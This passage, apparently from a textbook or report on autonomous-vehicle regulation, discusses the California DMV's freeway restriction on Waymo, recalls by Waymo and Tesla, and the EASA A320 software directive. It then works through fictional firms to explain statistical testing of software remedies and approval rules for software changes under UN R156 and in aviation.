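On 11 November, the DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). It found that the freeway service posed an "imminent hazard" to the public (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)) and said the incursions had recurred despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026)). Waymo replied that the Burlingame incident involved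 no collision or injury. By 17 November, it had also stopped driverless freeway service outside California, where the ban did not apply. The five areas affected were the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026)).

The order was proportionate. The failures were all on freeways, so the DMV barred Waymo from freeways and left its city service running. On 28 April, the DMV had replaced the older rules that its 2025 proposal set out to rewrite. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presented the new rules as a way to strengthen enforcement. A freeway ban also creates a safety risk, because cars that avoid freeways spend more time on streets with pedestrians and cyclists. But freeway work zones have people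 on foot beside fast traffic, and Waymo had already had two chances to solve the problem.

#### Two recalls on one day

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

One recall concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, then briefly lost sight of the officer and had a collision. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The update is for intersections, so it may not help a car that meets a police traffic break on a freeway.

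The other recall concerns cars entering closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counted 11 such entries that led to the recall. Waymo had no remedy when it filed the recall, and until it has one, keeping the cars off freeways is the only protection.

The DMV will lift its restrictions when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. It wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no timetable (Potter). It has also not announced a numerical threshold for reliability. With a published threshold, Waymo would know how much testing to do, and it would be harder for either side to change the requirement later. Waymo can collect some of the evidence now, because it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

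### Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA had already questioned a software remedy before the Waymo cases. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars equipped with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in the United States after an NHTSA investigation found that drivers could too easily stop paying attention. Tesla sent the cars an update with more prominent alerts and stricter checks on the driver.

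In April 2024, four months later, NHTSA opened a recall query. Drivers had crashed cars that already had the update, and the agency's tests of updated cars raised concerns. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it.

Waymo owns all the cars it recalled, so it can update every one. But its cars are harder for NHTSA to check independently. The agency can buy or borrow a Tesla and drive it on a test track, whereas for Waymo it relies mainly on the company's records and on outside witnesses such as Austin's schools. That may be partly why NHTSA took 11 months to question Waymo's remedy.

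### Airworthiness directives and the A320

An aviation authority issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design probably share. The directive sets out the repair and the time allowed, which might be several hundred flight hours for a slowly growing crack or "before the next flight" for a control fault. An airline may not fly an unrepaired aircraft after the deadline, whereas American car owners can keep driving a recalled car without having it repaired.

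On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from the pilots. At least 15 people went to hospital after it landed in Tampa. Airbus traced the probable cause to a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the moving surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computer when it ran software version L104.

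On 28 November Airbus warned airlines, and EASA issued an emergency directive. It took effect at the end of the next day and required airlines to fix each affected aircraft before its next flight, though an aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base. About 6,000 aircraft needed the work, over half of the A320 family then in service. For most, engineers reloaded the earlier software version, L103+, in two or three hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus said, fewer than 100 were still waiting.

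EASA acted on one event and a probable cause. Airlines cancelled or delayed flights over a busy weekend, a serious disruption that would have been needless if the diagnosis was wrong. But the computer could push down the nose of an aircraft with 180 people aboard, and the repair was quick. Airlines could also go back to L103+, which they had flown for years and the authorities had already approved, so nobody had to write new software in a hurry.

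Road companies can't always go back to an earlier release so easily. An old release may not work with new maps or sensors, and it brings back every fault that later releases fixed. Corrie should test a return to the previous version before each launch to confirm that it works.

### Checking that a repair works

The central question in both the Waymo and Tesla cases is how to tell whether a remedy has worked. Suppose Corrie's car has driven past school buses and its engineers have written an update.

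#### Reproduce the failure

Corrie first recreates the event in simulation or on a track with the old software. If the old version passes, the test has not reproduced the cause of the failure, so a pass by the new version is not evidence that the repair works.

If the old version fails in 30% of runs, ten clean runs with the new one are fairly good evidence of a change, because the old version would have ten clean runs in a row only 3% of the time. If the old version fails once in 100 runs, Corrie needs about 300 clean runs for similarly strong evidence.

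#### Test for side effects

In both of Waymo's defects, the car gave one rule priority over another. In the school-bus case, it put keeping out of the way ahead of waiting. On the freeway, it sometimes put avoiding other hazards ahead of staying out of a work zone. A remedy that changes the order can weaken the rule that used to come first. After the bus update, Corrie should test whether its cars now block fire engines. After a freeway update, it should test whether they brake too late for debris, or slow down so sharply at a stray cone that a truck hits them from behind.

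#### Release it in stages

Tern might install the update in ten cars for a week, then in 50, then in all 200. The fleet meets 5,000 school buses a year, or about 140 in a school week, so ten cars would meet about seven. Tern would almost certainly see a failure in that week if the update made cars fail at half the buses they met, but would have only a 7% chance of seeing one if they failed at one in 100.

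A slow release also leaves the defect in the other cars for longer. Tern can handle this by keeping cars with the old software away from school streets at pick-up times.

#### Count encounters

By the rule of three, Corrie needs about 3,000 bus encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its cars commit violations in fewer than one encounter in 1,000.

| Violations seen | Encounters needed | Time for Tern's fleet |
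|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22 school weeks |
| 1 | 4,700 | 34 school weeks |
| 2 | 6,300 | 45 school weeks, or more than a school year |

The rate claimed in Corrie's safety case is ten times lower, at one in 10,000. Showing that would take 30,000 clean encounters, or six years of Tern's driving.

A large fleet can do this much faster. A fleet of 3,000 cars that met school buses as often as Tern's do would reach 3,000 encounters in under two weeks. Waymo had a fleet of that size when it finished its update on 17 November 2025, so it could probably have known by early December whether violations had fallen below one in 1,000. Publishing that count would have given Austin's officials a better answer than a statement that performance had improved.

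Before-and-after comparisons need large samples too. If Tern's cars committed eight violations in 1,000 encounters before the update and two in the next 1,000, the rate would have fallen by 75%. But a split at least that favourable would occur about 5% of the time even if the update had no effect.

The rule of three also assumes that encounters are independent, and Waymo's freeway record shows that this can be badly wrong. Seven cars entered closed lanes on the same day in May, probably because they all ran the same software and made the same mistake. Likewise, if 100 cars correctly avoid one closure, that is little evidence that they would avoid others. The DMV should ask for the number of different closures, with different layouts, signs and lighting. If Waymo's test cars met 20 new closures a night, they would need 150 nights to meet 3,000.

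Corrie should ask someone other than the engineers who wrote the update to compare its logs with footage from the bus cameras.

### Which software changes need approval

An update that repairs one fault may invalidate the evidence used to approve the system. Authorities therefore want to review important changes before release, but reviewing every change would delay urgent repairs.

UN Regulation No. 156 (R156), in force since 2021, governs software updates in countries that use UN type approval. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update process. Before each update, it must work out whether the change affects anything that a type approval covers, and record the answer. If the change does, the manufacturer must contact the approval authority, which decides whether to extend the approval or require a new one. The software identification number also changes.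 If an installation fails, the car must return to its previous version or go into a safe state.

Under R156, the manufacturer first decides whether an update needs the authority's attention. The answer is clear for a new passenger-screen colour, which needs no fresh approval, and for Corrie's rewrite of pedestrian prediction, which does need the authority's attention. Waymo's release of August 2025 would have been harder to classify, because a change to predictions sounds like routine maintenance and nobody had set out to alter how the cars treat school buses. An auditor can test Corrie's judgement by picking several updates that it classed as unimportant and checking what changed on the street afterwards.

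In the United States, no federal official approves a car's software update before its release. Waymo could approve an urgent update on 30 October and start installing it six days later. Under R156, it might have had to wait for an authority's approval. Regulators can combine speed with scrutiny by letting a company restrict its cars at once and reviewing the permanent repair while the restriction is in place.

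#### Minor and major changes in aviation

Aviation authorities class a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. Fulmar's approved design organisation can usually approve a minor change, but a major one needs the authority's approval. If a change is so extensive that the authority has to investigate the whole aircraft again, Fulmar needs a new type certificate.

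EASA's guidance is stricter for critical software. A change to the code of a Level A or B program is normally major, unless it only adjusts a value within a range that Fulmar has already verified. That exception suits programs in which an engineer can see what each value does. Retraining the camera's neural network can alter millions of values without changing the code, and Fulmar could use the exception only if it had verified the whole range of possible networks, which is impossible in practice. Fulmar should expect EASA to treat each retrained network as a major change, in line with the agency's rule against learning in service.

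The classification also affects how quickly Fulmar can repair a fault. If the camera starts to outline taxiways, approving a retrained network could take months, although Skua's pilots can switch the camera off the same day.
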